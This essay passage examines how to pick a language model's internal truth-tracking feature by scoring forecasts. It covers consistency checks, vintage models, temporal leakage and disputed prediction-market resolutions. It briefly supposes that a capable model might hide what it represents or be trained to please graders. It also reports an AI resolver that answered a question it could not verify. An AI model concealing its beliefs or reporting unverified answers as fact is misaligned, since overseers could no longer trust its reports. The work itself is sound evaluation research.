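Informed opinion is probably most accurate on questions that resolve quickly, because forecasters soon find out when they are wrong. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) describes questions where feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. People can stay wrong about such questions for a long time. A test made up only of questions that resolve quickly therefore tends to favor the current-belief candidate.

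For example, suppose the current-belief candidate is right in 55% of its disagreements with the model-belief candidate on quick questions, but in only 30% on slow ones. Testing on more quick questions would make the tester more confident in choosing the current-belief candidate, even though it is the worse choice for slow questions.

### Checks that need no outcome

A tester can find some errors before any outcomes are known by checking whether forecasts contradict one another. Paleka et al. (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a system that generates questions, combines them into logically related sets, collects a model's forecasts and measures how badly they conflict. Four of the checks are below, where F is the forecast probability.

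| Check | Condition | A forecast that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.6 for a flood and 0.6 for no flood |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | 0.6 for "above four meters" and 0.5 for "over 400 centimeters" |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.3 for a river above five meters and 0.2 for one above four |
| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.4 for a flood, 0.3 for a rate rise, 0.1 for both and 0.5 for at least one |

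We can measure a conflict between probabilities by the profit someone could make from it. A forecaster that gives a probability of 0.6 to a flood and 0.6 to no flood should be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two bets, one that returns $1 if there is a flood and one that returns $1 if there isn't. Whoever sells it both bets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, making 20 cents either way.

Paleka et al. compared these measurements with Brier scores on questions whose outcomes were known. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but weak for others. Paleka et al. also released questions that resolve in 2028, so researchers can measure consistency now and accuracy later.

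This makes consistency a useful early filter. Contrast-consistent search trains probes to pass the negation check but not the and/or check, so a candidate that fails the and/or check badly is probably noisy or badly calibrated. However, Paleka et al. compared whole forecasting systems, and the correlation may be weaker among features of a single model.

False beliefs also pass every check if they are coherent. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a dam will hold back the river can assign a probability of 0.05 to a river level above four meters, 0.95 to a lower level and 0.02 to a level above five. So these checks, like contrast-consistent search, can't rule out a feature that follows human opinion. A dummy that always answers 0.5 also passes all four checks in the table perfectly.

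Another method, *reciprocal scoring*, scores forecasters on how well they predict what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed it for questions that nobody can resolve (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021). It might produce accurate forecasts because, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on (Astral Codex Ten, *Mantic Monday 11/15*). Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that did resolve. People scored this way were as accurate as people scored on outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

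Reciprocal scoring works well for people, but it is the wrong way to choose between these candidates because it rewards agreement with human belief. Suppose skilled forecasters give an event a probability of 0.3, the current-belief candidate gives 0.3 and the model-belief candidate gives 0.9. If the score is the squared distance from the forecasters' probability, the current-belief candidate gets a perfect 0 and the model-belief candidate gets 0.36, whether or not the event later happens.

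### Facts that already exist

Withheld data, such as a weather station's private readings or the results of unpublished experiments, lets a tester score the candidates without waiting for future outcomes or relying on opinion. The tester can seal the candidates' forecasts in the morning and score them in the afternoon, using the model now in service. The main drawback is that few people hold large amounts of data they have never published or described, and what they do hold may cover a single subject.

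We can get many more held-out facts by withholding data from the model instead of from the public. For a model trained only on text written before 1931, everything that happened afterward is held out, and we can already look up the outcomes. Telling an ordinary model to ignore what it has read about later events does not withhold that data.

The researcher Owain Evans calls such systems vintage models. In the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggests training a model on text up to 2019 and asking it to forecast the next five years, including how the pandemic would develop once the first evidence appeared. Evans says a leading model might need 50 trillion words of training text and cost $200 million or more to train. Scientific papers and encyclopedias survive well from earlier decades, but there is far less text overall. Another model could write variations on the old documents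 to make up the shortfall. A modern model might add modern knowledge, so Evans suggests first training a weaker model on clean old text and using that to write the variations.

### How clean are the models built so far?

Researchers built several vintage models in 2025 and 2026. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one called TypewriterLM and tested it alongside others. They showed each model a description of a historical event and asked what the event was and when it happened. Under their relaxed criterion, an answer counted as correct if it added accurate information to the description, even if the year was wrong. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

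| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text | Earlier events recalled | Later events "recalled" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (Levine and colleagues) | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (Michael Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | English text up to 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

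The figures are for versions trained to answer questions. The strict criterion, which also required the right year, found almost no leaks.

These low leakage rates probably understate how many later events are in the training text, because the models also fail to recall most events from before their cutoffs. TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of those earlier events, so it would probably recall at most a fifth of any later events in its training text. Dividing 0.6% by 20.3% suggests that about 3% of the later events might be in that text. The same calculation gives just under 2% for Talkie. These estimates are crude, since a leaked event may appear in only one document and be harder to recall, while some correct answers may be guesses based on the description.

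Levine and colleagues filtered their text for anachronisms, yet Talkie's output still names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and includes some details of the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to an error in how libraries date journals. A catalog may date a volume by the year its journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for one from before 1913.

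Old Chinese books are even harder to date because digital collections often give no publication date for them. Liu wanted to train a model on text from before 1840 and at first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method treated the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, as the name of a sixth-century dynasty. When Liu gave the trained model a list of emperors' reign names up to 1840, the model added the next one, which began in 1851.

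Liu then rebuilt the collection and trained Lüshi-1840, a model with 983 million parameters, on 1.28 billion characters. A search for signs of later text that the cleaning had not checked for still found at least four books written after 1840, which make up 0.05% of the text. One medical classic also contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

Liu also tested the model itself on histories written after 1840 that describe events year by year. Liu measured the model's surprise, meaning the average improbability it assigned to each character, relative to that of a modern model on the same text. This relative surprise was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, while ordinary modern models showed almost no change. But the rise began gradually in the 1820s, because the court records in the training text end in 1820. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late books that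 the search had found. A rise in surprise is therefore good evidence that a model lacks most later knowledge, but it can't show that a particular outcome is absent.

The tester can do better by searching the training text for each outcome and dropping any question whose answer appears there. This is practical for vintage models whose makers release the text or a list of sources, but the makers of most commercial models release neither.

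### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a well-known test of general intelligence that uses such a model. We would train the model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on these efforts, describes an early attempt by Hla. Hla took a model trained on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of several physical effects and the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to his theory. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, an idea close to light quanta. Most of its answers failed, and it often just imitated the language of old physics books.

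In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but lack a mechanism for inventing those assumptions. Hla's model failed, but this is weak evidence for Zahavy's claim because the model is small, and a larger one trained on more text might do much better.

Choosing between truth features does not require that kind of invention. The tester supplies the statement, such as "Starlight bends as it passes the sun", and each candidate only has to give it a probability. A model might do this well even if it could never have thought of the theory. The 1911 test also gives only one success or failure, and the tester needs dozens of independent disagreements between the candidates, so thousands of smaller results from the years after 1911 would be more useful.

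### Testing the method on history

With a vintage model, we can test the selection method itself, because we already know how the story continues. For a model that ends in 1930, the steps might be:

1. Search the model for candidates without using labels, and freeze them.
2. Orient the probes on facts that were settled by 1930, use encyclopedias and textbooks of the time to identify the current-belief candidate, and calibrate every candidate on events from 1931 and 1932.
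3. Score the candidates on outcomes from 1933 to 1940 and choose a winner.
4. Score all of them on outcomes since 1941, and see whether the same candidate still wins.

A live test can't include the last step until decades have passed. The delay also gives people time to correct mistakes. For example, biology textbooks in 1940 said that humans have 48 chromosomes, and researchers established the correct number, 46, only in 1956. A tester using the 1940 textbooks would have marked the right answer wrong. A candidate that wins in step 3 by predicting what textbooks will say should do worse in step 4 on questions like this one. A candidate that predicts what people will believe many decades later could still win in both steps.

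The tester could also measure the bias from quick questions by repeating step 3 with only the questions that resolved within a month. If the candidate chosen this way often loses in step 4, we should also be wary of using quick questions to test current models.

One run would be weak evidence, since choosing at random among four candidates would pick the later winner a quarter of the time. Ranke-4B, a family of vintage models with four billion parameters each, would allow several runs. According to daily.dev, the training text for its versions ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. If the five runs were independent, random choices would pick the later winner in all of them once in 1,024 tries on average. The evidence would be weaker than that because the versions share much of their training text and many of the later outcomes.

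The wording of the questions also affects accuracy. Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the style of the 1800s, for example changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A candidate in a vintage model could therefore fail on a question about 1936 because of the question's modern wording.

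### What might not carry over to a stronger model?

Existing vintage models are much weaker than the models we want to monitor. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% on a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would give about 25%. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, Talkie's base version scored 20.3 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. A vintage model this weak may have no advantage over informed people of 1930. If so, the two belief candidates would tie, and we would learn little about the selection method from the experiment.

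When *Chronologic* measured the probabilities that models gave to ready-made answers, Talkie did much better and led every category. Some of that lead came from style, since modern models tend to give modern phrasing a higher probability. But Talkie may also have knowledge that it cannot put into a good answer, and a probe might be able to read that knowledge.

Poor training text explains part of the weakness. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages as from human ones, and about 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. They also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computing. Talkie did worse on average, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap. Searching for candidates in both models would help show which differences come from the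 old text.

Even if the method works on Talkie, rival candidates may be harder to rule out in more capable models. A small model may represent only roughly what experts believe or what an official source will report, so its current-belief and record candidates would be easy to rule out. A more capable model could represent both in detail. It may also have been trained extensively to please human graders, or have learned to hide what it represents. The vintage test would therefore be more convincing if the method kept working across a series of increasingly large models.

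Evans suggests a cheaper way to get a much stronger vintage model. A developer trains a model on text up to 2021, makes two copies, then trains one further on the old text and the other on text from 2022 to 2024. The copies share the expensive first stage, although training in date order may make both slightly worse. The second copy also serves as a successor. A tester could choose a candidate in the old copy using outcomes since 2021, then check whether the same probe, or the same search, finds its counterpart in the newer one. These copies would be closer to the models now in use than a model with a 1930 cutoff is, but they leave only about five years of outcomes to check, so many of the slow questions would still be open.

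## How do resolved facts leak into training and spoil the test?

Testing on past questions avoids months of waiting for outcomes, but the test is valid only if the model has not been trained on the answers. *Temporal leakage* occurs when information about an outcome reaches the model, its prompt or the choice of questions before the tester scores the forecasts. Suppose the question is whether the central bank raised its rate in March, and the training text includes a news report of the rise. A feature that only encodes what was reported gives a probability of 0.99 and scores better than any candidate that forecasts the outcome. It therefore looks like a truth feature, although it won't help with questions whose answers have not yet been reported.

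The leak also removes the current-belief candidate's disadvantage. By the time the rise is in the training text, informed people know about it, so a feature that follows their opinion can be right too. If the training text also includes a forecasting website's 80% estimate for the rise, a candidate that answers 0.8 may look like the model's independent judgment when it is only a copy of that estimate.

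A sealed run on future events avoids leaked outcomes. However, the tester also uses resolved questions to calibrate the candidates and to check whether the model knows anything useful, and leakage can distort both steps.

### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka and colleagues imagine a question written in 2021 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher in 2025 might use the question to test a model whose training data ends in 2021. But given the date of the test, the model could infer that the answer was no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100.

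Real datasets have the same flaw. One set of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The question could not resolve to no until 2036, so its presence in the set reveals that the answer is yes. At least 3.8% of that set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of another set was trivial to answer for the same reason. To avoid this, the tester should use a past question only if every possible answer could have been known by the day of the test.

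Questions written from news reports after the event can also give away their answers, because news mostly covers things that happened. For example, one question in the set that Dai, Teehan and Ren generated from daily news is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which hardly anyone would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use such clues to answer over 80% of that set's yes-or-no questions correctly. A candidate feature that responded to the style of the questions could do the same.

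### Search results from the future

News articles added to the prompt of a past question may contain the answer. Researchers often try to prevent this by limiting the search to pages dated before the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this filter on about 390 resolved questions, with roughly 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the cutoff. At least one page revealed the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

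The leaks had four main causes:

- Websites update pages without changing their dates. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- Old pages carry new headlines. A 2016 article had a link to news of a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- Some dates are wrong. A page marked as last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- An omission can be informative. A timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 listed no war.

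El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer. When the model saw only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. When it saw only the pages that gave strong evidence or the answer itself, about five per question, its score was 0.108. The researchers chose only questions with leaked answers, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

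Even if a date filter removed every later page, the search engine's ranking would still reflect what has become important since. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A safer method is to save the pages before the outcome and search them with a simple word-matching program.

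### Training cutoffs are only approximate

OpenAI listed October 2023 as the training cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, and the model normally responded that it had no information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that Presidents Biden and Xi had met on November 15. This may have been a lucky guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit.

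Later information can also enter when people rate a model's answers after its main training, or through the instructions a developer places before every conversation. The instructions for one version of Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff. Fixed weights can't contain anything from after their release, so the release date is a safer limit than the cutoff.

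Human forecasts can leak into training even if the tester seals the candidates' answers before the outcome. From May 2023, for example, people on the betting site Manifold discussed whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model trained in 2024 could have read their odds and repeated them. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast, which it can't do by copying. A tester can also write questions that haven't appeared on any website, and collect human forecasts only after sealing the candidates' answers.

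### Why a comparison before and after the cutoff fails

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that the usual test for leaked outcomes relies on an unsound inference. Researchers compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff, and infer a leak if the scores are much better before the cutoff.

Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could be in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared its Brier score with the crowd's in each. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did better relative to the crowd on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the usual check would flag four of the five models for leaks they could not have had. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had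 the latest cutoff, and its questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to those months, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

The likely explanation is that a frozen model's knowledge goes out of date, so it legitimately forecasts better near its cutoff. Leakage produces the same pattern, and Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't distinguish the two. If a model's Brier score before the cutoff is 0.15, its score without leaks could have been anything from 0.15 to 1, and the same forecasts and outcomes would fit any value in that range. Asking more questions makes the 0.15 more precise but doesn't narrow the range. Ruling out the extreme values as implausible requires information from outside the test.

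*Simulated Ignorance Fails* told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction removed only 48% of the advantage they had on questions that resolved before all their knowledge cutoffs, compared with questions that resolved after them. The study attributes the remaining 52% to memory, but some of it could come from recency or easier questions.

### Small leaks have large effects

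Zhang and Stadie also model what a leak does to a single forecast. Let h be the forecast without the leak, y the outcome (1 or 0), and w the fraction of the distance that the leak pulls the forecast toward the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × h + w × y

The distance between forecast and outcome shrinks by a factor of 1 − w. The Brier score squares that distance, so the leak removes this share of it:

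1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

Moving a forecast halfway to the outcome (w = 0.5) removes 75% of its Brier score. For example, a forecast of 0.4 for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.36. Moving it halfway to the outcome gives 0.7, which scores 0.09. Even moving it 30% of the way (w = 0.3) removes 51% of the score.

The leak improves a candidate's score most on surprises, where the honest forecast was most wrong. A test of candidates relies on these same questions because informed people got them wrong. In the example, the leak multiplies the odds in the candidate's favor by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. After ten independent questions like this, the odds would favor it by about 270 to 1 over an equally good candidate without the leak.

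To check the formula, the researchers planted leaks in the training data of one of two copies of a Qwen model. Both copies trained on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, plus invented news documents about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 copies of it improved the score by 0.063. The formula fitted seven of ten groups of questions but overestimated the effect on the hardest ones, where the model learned less from the leak.

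### Two ways to measure a leak

The first method looks for a sudden change at the cutoff. The effect of recency should fade gradually, while memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a jump there suggests a leak. In the planted experiment, the jump was 0.052 for the copy trained on the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. But the average benefit from the planted outcomes was only 0.024. Because 83% of those outcomes were "no", the leaky copy became too likely to answer "no", which made it perform worse after the cutoff and enlarged the jump. The method is therefore better at detecting a leak than at measuring its size.

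The second method uses another model as a control, one that cannot have seen any of the outcomes:

inflation = target's change in score − control's change in score

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. On later questions, which neither model could have seen, they scored about 0.23 and 0.21. DeepSeek's score got worse by about 0.09 and GPT-5.1's by less than 0.01, so leaks may have improved DeepSeek's earlier score by nearly 0.09, from about 0.22 to 0.136.

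The calculation assumes recency affects both models equally. A weak control can make a clean model look leaky. When Zhang and Stadie compared a Qwen model with GPT-5, they found no significant leak, but using the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control raised the estimate to 0.055.

Their clearest result for a leading model was a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025, compared with forecasts that related models had submitted before the outcomes. Compared with models from other companies, the jump was only 0.034, which was not significant. They found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 or GPT-5.4 at their own cutoffs, but the test could easily have missed leaks smaller than about 0.08 to 0.11.

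A tester can apply the first method to each candidate separately. If one candidate's score jumps at the cutoff and the other's doesn't, the first candidate's score probably depends on remembered outcomes.

### What if the year were 2030?

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) look for leaks by changing the date in the prompt. In one prompt, they set the date to May 15, 2005, give current US growth, inflation and interest rates, and ask for the interest rate a year later. They tell the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. In a second prompt, they give the same figures but set the date to February 15, 2030. If the model follows the instruction, the two forecasts should be the same.

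The researchers collected 100 forecasts per prompt for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. All three models failed, and the differences were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. Given the figures from November 2008, the models usually predicted a recession when the prompt used the real date, but focused more on the risk of inflation when the date was changed to 2030. DeepSeek-V3.1's written explanations often mentioned no forbidden facts, so reading a model's reasoning is a poor way to find leaks.

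In a second version of the test, the model is allowed to use everything up to the real forecast date. Failing this version may mean only that the model knows background that a forecaster at the time would also have known. Models can also fail either version for harmless reasons, such as a habit of giving different forecasts for different months. Passing doesn't prove that there is no leak either, because leaked knowledge might change both forecasts equally.

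In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found subtler errors when they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past figures on US economic growth. When they asked for the first published figure, the answers resembled a blend of roughly two-thirds first figure and one-third later revision. When they told the model to ignore everything after the quarter in question, its answer still rose by about 0.16 percentage points for each percentage point by which the next quarter's growth beat expectations. They call this evidence preliminary because the link appears only after they adjust for recent growth and professional forecasts.

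The blending matters when a tester uses revised figures to distinguish a feature that tracks actual growth from one that tracks the first estimate. If the model was trained on the revisions, a feature that tracks memorized official figures could be mistaken for one that tracks actual growth.

The most direct check for memory is to give the model a date and nothing else. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked models whether US growth in a given quarter was above or below 2%. Models trained only on earlier text could not have memorized the answer, yet one scored 0.60, where guessing scores 0.5, because its biases happened to match the period. They therefore used a model trained without later text, rather than chance, as the baseline for seven modern models, and six did significantly better than it. A tester can run the candidates on similarly bare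 questions and drop topics on which any of them does suspiciously well.

### Training on outcomes deliberately

Some developers deliberately train models on outcomes, because events provide labels without human annotators. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles. For each question, the model read articles dated before the forecast and estimated the probability four times. The training rewarded estimates whose log score beat the average of the four. The table gives Brier scores on questions held out of training.

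| Test questions | Qwen3-32B before training | After training | Qwen3-235B, untrained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 293 written by people on Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 |
| 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 |

The improvement is substantial, although the original model did only slightly better than always answering 0.5. Part of the gain probably came from better calibration, since the calibration error on the Metaculus questions fell from 0.218 to 0.104. All the questions were yes-or-no, the forecasts looked at most several weeks ahead, and another language model determined the outcomes used in training.

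The study also relied on publishers' dates to keep later news out of the prompts, and such dates can be wrong. It separated training from testing by forecast date, with the last training forecasts from January 30, 2025, and the first test forecasts from February 1. A training question from late January could have resolved well into February, so the model may have learned outcomes that were relevant to some test questions.

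Training of this kind could make the test more informative by making the model's belief more accurate than informed opinion. But like any score based on declared outcomes, it rewards matching the declared outcome even when that outcome is wrong. The 5,120 outcomes have also shaped the model's weights, so they can no longer serve as held-out facts for testing any candidate in the model. The tester should search for candidates after this training, because it may have rotated the truth direction, and score them on later events.

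### What it costs to use the same outcomes twice

Even if the model never sees the outcomes, they can influence the candidates through the tester. Suppose that eight candidates are each right on 60% of questions and make independent errors. On a set of 100 questions, the best of the eight will score about 67% on average, but on new questions its expected score is still 60%. A tester who drops the weak candidates, tries other layers and scores again on the same questions adds to this overestimate each time.

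Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much reusing held-out examples can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with random values for 10,000 variables and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than half the time. They kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set to predict the label. The combination appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out examples because they had also used those examples to choose the variables.

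We can limit the harm from reusing held-out questions by revealing very little each time. If the tester has learned only k yes-or-no facts from the questions, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, and the risk of a false result is at most 2ᵏ times the usual one. So to keep the risk at 5% after learning whether each of three earlier candidates passed, the tester should require a p-value of at most 5%/8, or about 0.6%, from the next. If that candidate is right in 70% of disagreements, reaching this threshold takes 67 disagreements instead of 37.

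Dwork and colleagues also designed a program, Thresholdout, that controls access to the held-out data. If a result on the training data is close to the held-out result, the program returns only the training result. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added, which it does only a limited number of times. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in their experiment, but its formal guarantee requires far more data than a forecasting test can provide. By their formula, ten checks accurate to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would need about a million held-out questions. With only a few hundred resolved questions, it is simpler to use each one once.

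### A workable routine

A few precautions, added to the frozen weights and sealed forecasts of the basic procedure, close most of these routes:

1. Start with a released model, and freeze its standing instructions too.
2. Calibrate on questions that resolved at least a month after the release. Outcomes in the first few weeks may have been nearly certain before the model came out.
3. Write the test questions before anyone knows their outcomes, and keep every question in the set even if it turns out to be dull.
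4. If the prompts include articles, save the exact text on the day of the forecast.
5. Seal the candidates' probabilities, then collect the human forecasts.
6. Score the candidates only once, and use new questions for any candidate found later.

The month-long buffer doesn't have to delay the test. If too few calibration questions have resolved, the tester can seal the raw scores immediately and calibrate them later on a separate batch of questions, using a formula fixed in advance.

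## Who decides what happened, and what do disputed outcomes do to the test?

Even when no outcome leaks to the model, somebody has to declare what happened, and the tester scores the candidates against that declaration. Forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have declared outcomes for hundreds of thousands of questions. Their records show how often declaring outcomes goes wrong, and why.

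### Who resolves a question?

Every platform starts from a written rule for resolving a question. Metaculus compares its resolution criteria to a legal contract. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the text as closely as they reasonably can. According to Metaculus' *Question Writing*, they normally reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. A question can end without a yes or a no. Administrators declare it *ambiguous* if nobody can tell what happened because reports conflict or don't cover the event. They *annul* it if the facts are clear but a key assumption behind the question was false. Ambiguous and annulled questions don't count toward anyone's score.

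*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes two other arrangements. At Kalshi, a regulated American market, employees check the outcome against sources named in advance and pass unclear cases to a review committee. At Polymarket, a participant puts down a deposit and proposes an outcome, which stands unless someone else puts down a deposit to challenge it within a set period of between two hours and two days. Disputes can go to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, who submit sealed votes, reveal them later, and lose tokens for an incorrect vote.

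A Polymarket question resolves some time after the event. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket prices, dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the question's resolution rule. A tester who needs outcomes from after a model's release should do the same, because a question that resolved after the release may be about an event that was reported before it.

### Was it a suit?

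In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30. In June he went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it had no tie or wasn't a matching set (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). The BBC and Reuters called it a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*. But in May, UMA voters had ruled that a similar outfit was not a suit. The market first resolved to yes, then changed to no after nine days and several disputes. By then people had traded $242 million on it (The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*).

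Everyone could see what Zelensky was wearing, but the word "suit" was too vague to settle the question. Knowing more about the event would not have helped anyone forecast the answer. A record candidate that had picked up the ruling from May could have predicted the verdict, and a candidate that agreed with the BBC would have been marked wrong. Scoring truth features on this question would mostly measure how well each one predicts UMA votes.

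A question's format can also fail to allow for what actually happens. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) mentions a Polymarket question on the 2024 world blitz chess championship. The organizers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the market's structure allowed only one winner.

In a case from January 2026, the question was clearly worded but its source was inadequate. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a question about whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on its awards pages between mid-October and the end of December. The AI resolvers checked after that period had ended, when the live page could not establish what had been on it earlier. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, saw a "last updated" date from the right period on the current page and answered anyway.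 Claude Opus 4.5 either recognized that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page, depending on its instructions. The tester can avoid this problem by saving the source on the day of the deadline.

### How often do resolvers get it wrong?

Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, but the rate varies a lot. It annulled 15 of 424 questions in a tournament for AI forecasters in early 2025 (Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*) and 30 of 327 in spring 2026 (Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*).

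Formal disputes are rarer. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) found in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* that traders had challenged 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket questions, or 0.31%. The rate depended heavily on what settled the question.

| What settles the question | Share disputed |
|---|---|
| Automatic price feed | 0.08% |
| Sports officials | 0.15% |
| Financial-market data | 0.26% |
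| Only the question's own description | 0.66% |
| No identifiable source | 1.01% |
| Entertainment-industry sources, such as box-office trackers | 3.79% |

The last figure rests on only 18 disputes. Rules that are harder to read also attract more disputes. Each additional grade level of reading difficulty raised the odds of a dispute by 23% when Mahrous and Di Pietro compared questions on the same subject, from the same quarter and with the same type of source.

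A disputed answer may be right and an undisputed one wrong, so the dispute rate doesn't measure how often answers are wrong. The disputed questions accounted for 8.6% of the money traded, far more than their share of all questions, so some errors on small markets may go unnoticed because nobody has much reason to object.

To measure errors directly, someone has to resolve the questions again. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, an expert forecaster did this by hand for 100 randomly chosen questions that AI agents had resolved. The agents had made four mistakes: one wrong yes, one wrong no, and two answers to questions that they should have annulled. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%.

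Kota's resolvers did much worse. Three language models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, read the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions. The best single model matched Kalshi's answer 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence matched it 83.4% of the time. Accuracy was above 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on cryptocurrency and companies. The models were small or older and had at most ten sources per question, so these figures probably understate what a resolver built today could do.

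The meaning of "accuracy" is unclear for disputed questions. Wen, Zhou and Huang asked five models to resolve 259 disputed Polymarket questions, and the best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the final ruling on 89.6% of them. This figure measures agreement with the adjudicators, so a model that called Zelensky's outfit a suit would have been marked wrong.

Researchers who write their own questions about recent events may not check the answers at all. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) built a set of 784 questions to study when small models invent answers. The answers to 400 questions, all about events after the models' training cutoff, remain unverified. Kazei marked the other 384 as verified because they came with a source, but did not check them independently. An AI system with web search later regraded the models' responses to all 784 questions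 and flagged three false premises. Because this audit was automated and examined the reference answers only incidentally, three is not an estimate of how many are wrong.

### Random errors make the test longer

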